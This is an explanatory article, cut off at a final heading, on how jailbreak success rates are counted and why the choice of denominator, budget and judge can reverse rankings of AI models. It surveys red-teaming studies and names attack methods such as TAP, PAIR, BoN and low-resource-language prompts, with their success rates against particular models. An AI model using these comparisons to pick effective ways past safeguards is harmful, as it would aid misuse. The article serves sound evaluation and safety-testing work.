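# Choosing the right denominator when comparing jailbreak rates between models

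## What a jailbreak rate counts and what it divides by

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block, such as working malware or advice on making a chemical weapon. A jailbreak rate is the number of successful attacks divided by some measure of how much attacking took place. Developers and outside testers use these rates to rank models and to judge whether a new release resists misuse better than the old one. They use different denominators, which can be prompts, messages, conversations, attackers, hours or dollars, and changing the denominator can reverse the ranking of two models. Epidemiologists face the same problem when a study follows some patients for years and others for weeks, and much of what they have learned about it applies here.

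### Who attacks, and how a log becomes a percentage

Anthropic lists several layers of safeguards for its model Claude Fable 5: safety training of the model itself, classifiers (separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests), access controls, and offline monitoring. Testers often attack several layers at once, so "the model" in a jailbreak rate generally means the model plus whatever protection surrounded it during the test. An ordinary jailbreak rate also counts every jailbreak as one, although Anthropic points out that they differ in severity, with some unblocking a minor misbehaviour and others opening up a wide range of harmful outputs.

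Both developers and outside evaluators try to jailbreak models. Anthropic reports internal and external red-teaming (deliberate attack in search of weaknesses) of its cyber safeguards, and it takes submissions from independent researchers through the bug-reporting platform HackerOne. The research organisation FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), tested four leading models under identical conditions and reported what a reliable jailbreak of each would cost. Two could be jailbroken for under $300 each, and the other two withstood the attacks. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, written for the company Scale AI, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) sent 1,849 cyber-misuse prompts to a range of models. The leading open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) produced a violation on 44% of them, and every closed frontier model stayed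 under 16%. A ranking by Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future* (2026), combines four public evaluations with a test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques.

Members of the public also attack models, some of them for money. The security company Gray Swan runs open contests, and Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the latest version offers $300,000 in prizes. A growing share of the work needs no human attacker. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used an attacker model to test three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests, and a panel of five other models decided which attacks had succeeded.

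One of these results is in dollars per jailbreak and another is in violations per prompt. Each is calculated from a log. The tester first fixes a list of attack goals, which are the harmful requests an attacker wants fulfilled, however the attacker words them. The attacker sends a prompt and the model generates a response, which counts as one attempt. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "target call" and counts every independently generated response, even when several come back from a single request. A judge, either a person or a program, then marks whether the response is a violation, meaning that the model gave the forbidden help. People do dispute these marks. SecurityWeek reported in June 2026, for example, that Anthropic disputed an alleged jailbreak of Fable 5 soon after the launch. Finally, the tester groups the marks into some larger unit and divides to get a percentage.

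The rolling-up lets in a good deal of ambiguity. The standard statistic is the attack success rate, or ASR. For *n* goals and a budget of *B* attempts on each, He and colleagues define it as

ASR@B = (1/*n*) × Σ *s*ᵢ(*B*),

where *s*ᵢ(*B*) is 1 if at least one of the first *B* responses on goal *i* is a violation, and 0 otherwise. Testing on a goal stops at the first success. Despite the name, this is a fraction of goals and not of attacks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the term misleading for that reason, and Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, make the same distinction. A goal that falls at the first attempt also counts exactly as much as one that falls at the last. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes to repair this by discounting successes that took more queries.

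Other testers define attack success rate (ASR) differently. Franco divides confirmed jailbreaks by total attempts, but an attempt in that study is one run of an attack method on one goal, which may involve many responses. An adaptive search called TAP therefore has 7,826 attempts, one per goal, while a set of six fixed disguises called H4RM3L has 46,956, six per goal. Against Claude Opus 4.8, TAP succeeded in 8.5% of its runs. Pooling all four attack methods in the study lowers the figure to 2.0% (1,315 confirmed jailbreaks in 66,954 attempts), because the disguises almost never worked and make up 70% of the denominator. Franco sensibly avoids the pooled figure and compares the three models only on methods used against all three.

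It helps to distinguish four units: attackers, goals, conversations and attempts. An attacker (a person, a team or a program) pursues one or more goals and opens one or more conversations for each. A conversation is a thread in which the model can see what came before, and it contains one or more attempts. The units don't always nest neatly, since many attackers may pursue the same goal. Some test designs also merge conversations and attempts. For example, He and colleagues show the model only the current prompt at each call, so every attempt is in effect its own conversation.

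In a public contest, the success rate per attacker can be much higher than the rate per attempt. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 1,179 of the 4,508 red teamers in its November 2026 challenge achieved a break. They made 5.7 million attempts, counted as user messages, and 157,308 of these were breaks. The success rate is therefore 26% per attacker but 2.8% per attempt. Either number could appear in a headline, and a reader who saw the 26% for one model and the 2.8% for another would wrongly conclude that the first was much easier to jailbreak.

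### Risk, rate and prevalence

Jailbreak studies tend to use "rate" for several quantities that epidemiology names separately. One is prevalence, the share of a population that has a condition at a given moment. If a clinic screens 120 people for diabetes and finds that 20 already have it, the prevalence is about 17%.

The clinic then plans to follow the other 100 people for ten years to see who develops diabetes. Fifty stay for the whole period, and 10 of them develop it, after five years on average. The other 50 move away after two years. By then 2 of them have developed it, after one year on average.

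Risk is the share of people who develop a condition within a stated period. Rothman (2002) points out in *Measuring Disease Occurrence and Causal Effects* that a newspaper's "2% risk" of dying from heart disease at age 60 cannot be interpreted without knowing whether it covers a year or a lifetime. Measuring risk also requires following everyone for the whole period, which the clinic did not do. Dividing its 12 cases by 100 people gives 12%, but this treats the 48 people who left healthy after two years as though they stayed healthy for ten. Among the people who stayed, the ten-year risk was 20%.

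Dividing by time solves this problem. Each person contributes the years during which the clinic could have recorded a first diagnosis, so the count stops at diagnosis, at departure or at the end of the study. The people who stayed contribute 40 × 10 + 10 × 5 = 450 person-years, and those who left contribute 48 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 98. Twelve cases over 548 person-years is about 22 per 1,000 person-years, which epidemiologists call the incidence rate. Using this rate also corrects the comparison between the groups. By raw share, those who stayed look five times as prone to diabetes as those who left (20% against 4%). Per 1,000 person-years, the rates are 22 and 20, so nearly all of the apparent difference came from how long each group was observed.

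An incidence rate can exceed 1, so it is not a probability, although the two are easy to confuse. Rothman gives the example of 47 cases in 158 person-months, which is 0.30 cases per person-month or, equivalently, 3.57 cases per person-year.

For jailbreaks, the equivalent of person-time is exposure, the amount of attack a model has undergone, measured in a stated unit such as attempts or hours. Risk is the share of goals, conversations or users with at least one violation by a stated limit. The rate is the number of violations divided by total exposure. Prevalence is harder to carry over. Its nearest equivalent is probably the share of goals for which a working jailbreak exists on a given day. That share falls when the developer patches a jailbreak and rises when somebody finds another.

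In these terms, the attack success rate (ASR) is a risk, and the budget *B* takes the place of the ten years. The CDC, the US public health agency, also calls a risk a "rate" when it defines the "attack rate" of an outbreak as the proportion of a population that falls ill during it. An ASR reported without its budget has the same defect as the newspaper's 2%.

Published jailbreak studies report both risks per goal and crude rates per attempt, but they less often account for unequal exposure as an epidemiologist would. Chouldechova and colleagues describe an earlier paper that reported success rates of 89% for a new attack method and 31% for an established one on the same model. The new method was counted as succeeding on a goal if the best of 392 responses was a violation, while the established method got only one response. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival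 on a new drug with three-year survival on the standard one, which no medical journal would accept. Their case concerns attack methods, but the same error is just as easy to make when comparing models.

### Two models, two rankings

In this invented example, attackers hold 1,000 conversations with each of two models, and each conversation ends at its first violation.

| | Model A | Model B | B divided by A |
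|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| Attempts | 2,000 | 8,000 | 4.0 |
| Violations | 40 | 80 | 2.0 |
| Share of conversations with a violation | 4% | 8% | 2.0 |
| Violations per 1,000 attempts | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |

B's jailbreak rate is twice A's per conversation but half A's per attempt. The 0.50 in the last row is a rate ratio, which is one model's rate per unit of exposure divided by the other's.

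Chance is not a plausible explanation for the reversal. By the usual approximation, the logarithm of the rate ratio has a standard error of √(1/40 + 1/80) ≈ 0.19, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.34 to 0.73 for the rate ratio if attempts are independent. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two risks is about 1.4 to 2.9 if conversations are independent. The first interval is entirely below 1 and the second is entirely above it. Collecting more data of the same kind would narrow both intervals but would not resolve the contradiction.

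The two rows are related by the average number of attempts per conversation. Because a conversation holds at most one violation, multiplying the rate per attempt by that average gives the share of conversations with a violation, which is 2% × 2 = 4% for A and 1% × 8 = 8% for B. B's rate per attempt was half of A's, but its attackers made four times as many attempts per conversation. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes about a 60% chance of at least one success over 90 independent attempts, even though the model stays the same.

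Both comparisons are correct, but they measure different things. A team that has to investigate every conversation in which an attacker got through needs the first, 8% against 4%, because it reflects the workload these attackers created. Someone interested in how well each model withstands a single attempt needs the second, 10 against 20 per 1,000 attempts. The second is closer to what people usually mean by robustness, but only if the attempts on A and B are of the same kind.

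A buyer choosing between the models probably wants to know which one would be jailbroken more often if the same attackers put the same effort into both. The totals in the table are not enough to determine that. Even comparing the models at an equal number of attempts requires a record of the attempt on which each violation occurred.

In 960 of A's 1,000 conversations, the attacker stopped without getting a violation, so success rarely explains why the conversations were so short. The tester may have capped conversations with A at a few attempts, A's refusals may have been blunter and made people give up, or B may have happened to draw more persistent attackers. Each explanation calls for a different correction, and we can't tell from the table which is right.

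### Effort, skill and adaptation

Rothman notes that an incidence rate treats all units of time as equivalent, whichever person they come from. This is often tolerable for person-years, but treating jailbreak attempts as equivalent is a strong assumption because attackers differ in effort, skill and how far they adapt to the model's responses. A fair comparison between models has to account for all three.

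The table already partly shows differences in effort through the number of attempts. But that number is an incomplete measure, since one person may spend an afternoon composing a single message while a script sends a thousand. Nguyen and colleagues make the same point about automated attacks, where equal numbers of responses can take different amounts of computation because some attacks use helper models or produce longer outputs.

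Red teamers' results vary enormously. In the Gray Swan figures, about three-quarters of them never achieved a break, and those who did averaged 133 breaks each. Some of that gap must reflect persistence rather than skill, though the totals don't show how many messages the successful red teamers sent. Still, if one model attracted more of the 1,179 successful attackers than another, its rate per attempt would probably be higher for reasons unrelated to its safeguards.

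Adaptation is the hardest of the three to fit into a denominator. An adaptive attacker reads a refusal and changes method, so its attempts are not interchangeable in the way that years of follow-up roughly are. In Franco's tests against Opus 4.8, the adaptive search TAP succeeded on 8.5% of goals, and PAP, a one-shot persuasion attack that gets no feedback from the model, succeeded on 3.0%. A TAP run can also send more prompts, so effort accounts for some of the gap. Against the newer Fable 5.1, TAP succeeded on 8.8% and PAP on 7.6%. The two models therefore look about equal if tested only with TAP, but Fable 5.1 looks two and a half times as easy to break if tested only with PAP. Franco also changed the attacker's skill between the two models' tests by using a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the difference.

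## Define the claim and judge both models alike

Neither rate helped the buyer choose between models A and B, because neither measured what the buyer wanted to know. Statisticians call the exact quantity that a measurement should estimate its estimand, and medical researchers increasingly write it down before they run a trial. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, lists five attributes of an estimand: the population, the treatments, the endpoint, the summary measure, and the handling of "intercurrent events", which happen to patients after the trial has begun. Jailbreak studies rarely define what they are estimating in this much detail. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature and often found that the definition of attack success rate (ASR) was ambiguous and the code for calculating it was missing.

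### Writing the estimand down

For a jailbreak rate, a complete estimand covers the model and its settings, the attack goals, the attacker and the attacker's resources, the criterion for success, and the rule that turns many attempts into one result. A buyer worried about fraud might write:

> Of the requests for help with fraud that the model should refuse, the jailbreak rate is the share that a person with no jailbreaking experience could get fulfilled at least once in 50 attempts, using the consumer app on its default settings in December 2026. A request is fulfilled if the reply would help someone carry out the fraud.

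Changing almost any part of the claim's definition could change the measured jailbreak rate. The consumer app may have classifiers and a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) that the bare model lacks. Developers also update hosted models without notice, so the definition should include the test date.

All possible requests for help with fraud form a population, and a tester tries only a sample of them. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Some pairs of models differ significantly on the benchmark but not across that population. NIST worked with ordinary knowledge tests, but the distinction also applies to jailbreaks. If a tester samples 50 goals and attackers achieve half of them, the 95%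 interval for the success rate across the wider population runs from about 36% to 64%, however many attempts went into each goal.

The sample also has to consist of requests that a model ought to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten "political activities" requests that Chu and colleagues had used earlier to compare 17 attack methods. They found that complying with one of them would clearly have broken OpenAI's usage policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A model that answered all ten would have an ASR of 100%, even though most of its behaviour was acceptable or debatable.

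A claim about what a person with no experience could do rules out automated searches and prompts tuned by experts. A claim about the worst a skilled attacker could do requires allowing both, and letting attackers tailor their prompts to each model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends always using the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, but using the same prompts only if the evaluator wants to know how models respond to those particular prompts. This guidance covers capability tests and explicitly leaves out red-teaming, but by analogy, a fixed set of jailbreak prompts measures resistance to that set, which one developer may already have patched against.

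The buyer's estimand doesn't count a willing but useless answer as a success, though other studies would. The annotators for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges, marked a response as harmful if it showed intent to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. StrongREJECT, a common scoring scheme, rates how specific and convincing the answer is. Willingness is probably the right criterion for testing whether a model follows its developer's policy, and usefulness is probably the right one for testing whether it gives attackers real help.

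"At least once in 50 attempts" is one of several possible rules for turning attempts into a result. Suppose that each of ten attack wordings works on a different tenth of the goals. An attacker who can try all ten wordings achieves every goal, while one who must use the same wording for every goal achieves only 10% of them. Published studies have called both kinds of result an ASR. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured the gap for two families of attack on three models. The share of goals achieved by the best single configuration was 18 to 33 percentage points lower than the share achieved by at least one of the tested configurations.

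Jailbreak definitions tend to omit events that cut an attack short, which are similar to the intercurrent events of a clinical trial. Suppose the developer bans an attacker's account after 20 of 50 planned attempts. For the buyer's claim, the ban is part of the protection, so the goal counts as not achieved. For a claim about the model's own training, we don't know how attempts 21 to 50 would have gone, so the tester should either arrange for an account that won't be banned or record the attack as unfinished.

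Once the estimand is on paper, the denominator mostly follows from it:

| Claim about a model | What to count | Denominator | What must match between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single attempt is less likely to work | Violations on the first attempt | First attempts, one per goal | Goals and how attackers word them |
| Harder for a novice to break | Novices who achieve an assigned goal | All novices who start | Goals, time limit, prior experience |
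| Holds out better against a determined attacker | Goals achieved within the budget | Goals attacked | Budget, skill, freedom to adapt |
| Fewer violations in use | Conversations with a violation | All conversations in a random sample of real use | Period, method of sampling |
| Costlier to break | Goals achieved | Dollars spent, including on failures | Goals, attackers, what counts as a cost |

The last row is easy to get wrong. Suppose attackers will spend up to $1,000 on each of ten goals. Against one model, they achieve five goals for $100 each and spend the full $1,000 on each of the other five without success, for a total of $5,500, or $1,100 per success. Against a second model, they achieve all ten goals for $300 each. Averaging over the successes alone makes the first model look a third as expensive to break ($100 against $300), but it is almost four times as expensive once the spending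 on failed goals is included.

The row on violations in use depends on both the product and its users. A model whose users rarely attack it will do well on this measure even if its safeguards are weak. The measure suits a claim about how much harm occurs, but it is not evidence that the model would resist the other model's attackers.

### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together justify comparing ASRs. Conceptual coherence means that the two estimands are worth comparing, in that a difference between them would support the claim. Measurement validity means that each ASR measures its estimand. A confidence interval addresses neither condition, because it accounts only for sampling error, and most errors in jailbreak comparisons are systematic.

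They make this precise with a threat model that has three parts: a criterion *s* that settles whether a response is a violation, a distribution *D* of attack goals, and the conditions *C* under which attackers work. In an actual test, a judge stands in for *s* and a list of requests stands in for *D*. For a goal drawn at random from *D*, two of the estimands that people call ASR are

*a*₁ = Pr(the single response is a violation)

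*a*ₖ = Pr(at least one of *k* responses is a violation).

A comparison lacks conceptual coherence when a tester compares one model's *a*₁ with another model's *a*ₖ, and even a perfect judge would not fix this. It lacks measurement validity when both models have the same estimand but the judge or the list of requests distorts the result for one of them.

Running an identical procedure on both models does not guarantee either condition. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a developer that trains a new release on a public benchmark. The benchmark hasn't changed, but it no longer measures the same thing. An identical procedure isn't always necessary, either. An evaluator comparing toxic speech in English and French needs one definition of toxicity but different test materials.

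### One response against 392

Their main case is the 2023 comparison of 89% with 31% described earlier. It compared a new attack, Huang and colleagues' Generation Exploitation, with an established one, GCG, on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. GCG ran for 500 steps on each goal and then produced a single response. Generation Exploitation produced 392 responses for each goal, eight under each of 49 output settings, and a scoring program picked the most promising one for the judge. The 31% therefore estimates *a*₁, and the 89% is close to an estimate of *a*₃₉₂.

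How much could the extra responses matter? Suppose every response on a goal has the same chance *p* of being a violation, independently of the others. One response fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* responses all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one violation is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

For *p* = 0.01 and *k* = 392, this is 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98. The formula gives 89% when *p* is just under 0.6%, so an attack that worked about once in 180 responses could have produced the winning score against an attack that worked 31% of the time.

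Generation Exploitation actually did better than that per response. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, under nearly every output setting about 20% of single responses were violations. This is still below GCG's 31%, although the figures come from different runs. For a fairer test, they suggest giving GCG 392 chances too, by judging responses to 392 of the intermediate prompts from its 500 steps.

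With repeated sampling, the share of single responses that were violations barely changed between settings, but the share of goals with at least one violation in 49 responses rose as the output became more random. For example, if a fifth of the goals always produce a violation and the rest never do, the rate is 20% for a single response and still 20% after 49. If every goal instead has a 20% chance of producing a violation on each attempt, the single-response rate is also 20%, but practically every goal will have produced at least one violation after 49 responses. Two models with identical single-response rates can therefore differ greatly in how well they withstand a persistent attacker. For the same reason, putting an average *p* into the formula gives too high a result whenever goals differ in difficulty. The formula doesn't hold for an attacker who learns from refusals, because the attempts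 are no longer independent.

Repeating a plain request can work about as well as a purpose-built attack. Chu and colleagues counted each of their 17 methods as successful on a goal if any of roughly 50 tries worked, but their baseline sent the plain request only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, that baseline succeeded on 31% of goals. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each, with the output set to be highly random, and got at least one violation on 83% of them. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88%, plus or minus 4 points, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable. But anyone who reports a best-of-50 figure for a jailbreak should also report the success rate from sending each plain request 50 times.

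Nguyen and colleagues found a full reversal in the ranking of two attacks on the small model Vicuna-7B. The DeepInception attack achieved 32% of goals with one response per goal, while a rewriting attack achieved 64% with up to 25. When both were limited to five responses per goal, DeepInception achieved 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. The researchers also cut the number of separate searches the rewriting attack could run, so its smaller response budget doesn't account for the whole change.

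Some of the successes counted in the 83% for repeated plain requests may be judging errors. Highly random output is often incoherent, and with 50 responses per goal, a judge has 50 chances to mistake nonsense for compliance.

### What the judge adds

Let *a* be the true share of responses that are violations. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real violations that it marks as violations, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it marks as violations. The rate that a study can expect to report is then

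expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to construct an example of two equally safe models that get different scores. Half of each model's responses are violations, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the expected ASR is 0.46 for one model and 0.60 for the other. These figures imply that the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first model, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. The judge is equally accurate on both models but makes a different mix of mistakes on each, so using the same judge is necessary in practice but not sufficient for a fair comparison.

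There is good evidence that judges' errors depend on the model. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion noticed that their judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a violation, which seldom happened with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that, in the same work, a rule-based judge gave ASRs of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge reversed the order, giving 64% and 36%.

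*A Coin Flip for Safety* compares judges with human labels on 6,642 responses from four open-weight models. In a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were right slightly more than half the time on average. The HarmBench classifier, a widely used judge, was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain harmful requests and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

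The "coin flip" needs a qualification, because the annotators saw only responses that another automated judge had already flagged, which excluded most easy cases, such as flat refusals. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges on two other human-labelled sets and found that they did much better. On the set that included refusals, the HarmBench classifier agreed with people 88% of the time and the best judge, JADES, 92%. JADES did even better on the other set, which had no refusals, so the missing refusals can't fully explain the difference. The two studies also used different models, attacks and definitions of a violation.

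Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can change a result. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, with 50 goals per model, and scored the responses in three ways. The first, keyword matching, counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second used a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third used Qwen3-30B as a judge following the StrongREJECT instructions. The attack using low-resource languages (those with little training data) achieved 144 of 150 goals (96.0%) under keyword matching, the highest of the eight, but 4 of 150 (2.7%) under the Qwen3 judge, the lowest. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 responses that the researchers reviewed had only translated the request back into English.

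The classifier and the Qwen3 judge disagree with each other as well as with keyword matching, so lax keyword matching doesn't fully explain the differences. The classifier counted 94 successes in 150 low-resource-language attacks, far more than the Qwen3 judge did. For DeepInception, the classifier counted none and the Qwen3 judge counted 56.

Averaged over all eight attacks, Vicuna was the easiest model to break under every judge, so the overall ranking of models changed less from judge to judge than the ranking of attacks did. The order of two models could still reverse within a single attack. For an attack called PAIR, the classifier gave Llama 2 a higher jailbreak rate than Qwen3 (60% against 34%), but the Qwen3 judge gave it a lower one (8% against 20%). The second difference is only 4 goals against 10 and could be due to chance.

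In a separate test, Nguyen and colleagues sent each of the 50 plain requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times at a default setting. Under keyword matching, every request succeeded at least once, compared with 80% under the classifier and 50% under the Qwen3 judge. An informal manual check suggested about 42%. Without independent human labels, a gap between two judges does not show which one is wrong, but the manual check makes the 100% from keyword matching hard to believe.

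A judge's false positives inflate ASR more when attackers make more attempts per goal. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of responses from a model that never produces a violation. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success on a goal is about 10% after 10 attempts and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% after 100. Two perfectly safe models would therefore appear to have ASRs of about 10% and 63% if attackers made 10 attempts per goal on the first and 100 on the second.

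A 1% false-positive rate is optimistic. The lowest rates in Mu's comparison were 5.8% on the set with refusals and 3.9% on the set without. At 5.8%, 10 independent attempts produce a false success on 45% of goals. Independence is close to the worst case, though, and repetition adds far fewer false successes if the judge's mistakes all come from misreading a few particular goals.

### Correcting for judge error

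If the judge's error rates are known, the expected-ASR formula can be solved for the true rate:

*a* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for disease screening. It correctly gives the same result for the two equally safe models: (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) already applies it to automated judges, with error rates estimated from a set of human-labelled responses. Using it to compare jailbreak rates is a small extension by analogy. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that really are violations. In one comparison, this moved the attack with the highest ASR to last place. But precision depends on how common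 violations are, so a value measured on a weak model will be too high for a strong one.

The Rogan–Gladen correction needs separate error rates for each model. Suppose a tester instead pools the labels from the two equally safe models, which gives a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.23. The corrected rates are then 0.38 and 0.62. The gap between the models has grown from 14 points to 23 because the formula divides any leftover error by TPR − FPR, which is 0.6 here. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that sharing calibration in this way can reverse a comparison. On a set of biology questions, the shared correction ranked the less accurate of two models higher with high confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting TPR − FPR, known as Youden's *J*, for each model, and distrusting a shared correction when the two values differ.

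Even with the right error rates for each group, the correction can be very imprecise. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) works through a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arises because the test's false positive rate was measured on only 32 people without HIV. The corrected estimate can also fall below zero when the assumed error rates don't fit the data, as with a reported ASR of 0.5% and an assumed FPR of 1%.

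Large attack budgets make the problem worse, because the formula needs error rates for the same unit the ASR counts. If the ASR counts goals after 100 independent attempts, a 1% false-positive rate per attempt becomes 63% per goal. A tester also won't know the 1% exactly. If the judge flags two of 200 responses that the tester has labeled harmless, the 95% interval for its false-positive rate is roughly 0.1% to 3.6%. Over 100 attempts, that interval implies false successes on 11% to 97% of goals, which is too wide a range to correct the ASR.

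For large budgets, it is probably better to have people check every response the judge flags, without knowing which model wrote it. An attack normally stops at its first flagged success, so reviewers have only one response per goal to check at a time. If the reviewer rejects it, the attack should resume with its remaining budget. Otherwise, an early false alarm means the remaining attempts are never made.

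Checking flagged responses doesn't reveal the violations that the judge missed, and there can be many. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated judges that monitor AI agents handling transactions, the judge detected only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure, and in one batch it flagged nothing. No correction can recover a true rate from zero flags. Zero successes can put an upper limit on a model's jailbreak rate only if the judge would have detected a success, so reviewers also need to read a random sample of both models' responses that the judge passed as harmless.

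## Choose a unit of attacker effort

Once the tester has defined the claim and checked the judge, both models need to face the same amount of attack. Two tests can have equal numbers of conversations and still differ many times over in computing costs or hours of expert work. Published jailbreak studies measure effort in at least seven units:

| Unit | What it can hold equal | What can still differ | Who can count it |
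|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Fresh starts | Length of each conversation | Tester, developer |
| Turn | Length of each conversation | Retries within a turn | Tester, developer |
| Attempt | Responses from the tested model | Work that goes into each prompt | Tester, developer |
| Attacker-model call | Use of a helper model that writes prompts | Size of the helper, attempts on the tested model | Tester |
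| Computation | Arithmetic done by all the models involved | Human work, limits on access | Whoever runs the models |
| Dollar | Money spent | Prices, work done beforehand | Tester |
| Hour of skilled work | People's time | Skill, use of automation | Tester, mostly from self-reports |

A developer monitoring its own service can count conversations, turns and attempts, although it may not know which accounts belong to the same attacker. It can't see how many other models the attacker consulted or how long they spent planning. Test results meant for comparison with real use should therefore include at least one unit the developer can count.

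### Conversations and turns

*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, divides the number of jailbroken conversations by the total number of conversations. This compares two models fairly only if attackers get equally long conversations with both, which was not the case for models A and B.

Attack success can rise sharply with the number of turns. In *AutoAdv* (2025), an automated attack succeeded 86% of the time with five turns and 35% with one. The paper attributes the difference to the attacker learning from the model's replies and steering the conversation gradually. But five separate attempts with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once 1 − 0.65⁵ ≈ 88% of the time. This assumes all goals are equally difficult, so the true figure for five fresh starts is probably lower. Still, most of the gain could have come from having five chances. *MT-JailBench* (2026)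 notes that one multi-turn attack may beat another because of better prompts, better decisions about when to retry or change direction, or simply a larger search budget.

A tester can reduce the problem by capping turns. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) allows each multi-turn attack one conversation of at most five turns per goal, and adjusts the single-turn attacks so that they make roughly as many calls to the tested model. Even with a cap, the number of attempts can rise while the number of turns stays the same if the attacker may discard a refusal and resend a message from the same point in the conversation.

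### Attempts

He and colleagues use the attempt as their main unit for three reasons. Every attack on a hosted model needs responses from it, whereas only some attacks use a helper model. Attempts are limited, because providers cap how fast users can send requests and may suspend accounts that keep sending harmful ones. Anyone running a test can also count attempts directly.

In the Fair-ASR experiment, the researchers ran 11 attacks on five models. They used 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and allowed up to 100 attempts on each. They counted calls to the attacker's helper model separately. For the attacks that could use all 100 attempts, they calculated ASR@B at every budget from 1 to 100, which gives a curve for each attack instead of a single percentage.

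Which of two attacks looks stronger can depend on how many attempts the tester allows. On Llama-3.1-8B, the adaptive search TAP achieved 60.5% of goals within 5 attempts, against 43.5% for an attack called BoN. Within 100 attempts, TAP achieved 91.5% and BoN 96.0%. BoN's final lead is only nine goals out of 200, which could be due to chance, but the same reversal appeared on a second set of 100 requests. Averaged over all five models, TAP led by 36.4% to 27.2% at 5 attempts, the two were tied at 30 attempts, and BoN led by 78.6% to 71.6% at 100.

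A shared budget doesn't settle the ranking of models either. These are the shares of the 200 goals that three of the attacks achieved within 100 attempts on two OpenAI models:

| Attack | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | Easier to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoN | 71.0% | 54.5% | gpt-oss-120b |
| PAIR | 30.5% | 78.5% | GPT-4o |
| ReNeLLM | 97.0% | 98.5% | About equal |

The gaps under BoN and PAIR are both too large to plausibly be due to chance. The reversal also appeared on the second set of requests (74% against 57% under BoN, 36% against 69% under PAIR) and when the researchers replaced PAIR's helper model with a different one. PAIR, unlike BoN, adapts to the model's responses. He et al. suggest that the gpt-oss models word their refusals very similarly, which may have given another adaptive attack little information to use. The same explanation could apply to PAIR.

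A buyer can't resolve this by averaging BoN and PAIR, because the average would depend on which attacks the tester included. The buyer has to specify who chooses the attack when defining the estimand. If attackers can pick the strongest of the 11 attacks, the relevant row is ReNeLLM, and these two models offer almost no protection at this budget.

Even a unit as simple as the attempt needs counting rules. For example, He and colleagues count refusals, responses that a filter blocks, and responses generated while an attack is warming up as attempts. Their own attack, ReCode, achieved 46 of 100 goals against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1,580 attempts, 40% of which the provider's filter blocked. The success rate is 2.9% per attempt, but it would be 4.9% if the blocked attempts were left out. A tester who left them out for one model but not for another would make the comparison unfair to the first by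 ignoring the protection its filter provides.

Some attacks also use the tested model as a helper. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues that limited two attacks to five responses per goal, the rewriting attack used the tested model to reword prompts and check for refusals. These calls did not count toward the five, although a provider would have seen them in its logs.

### Attacker calls and computation

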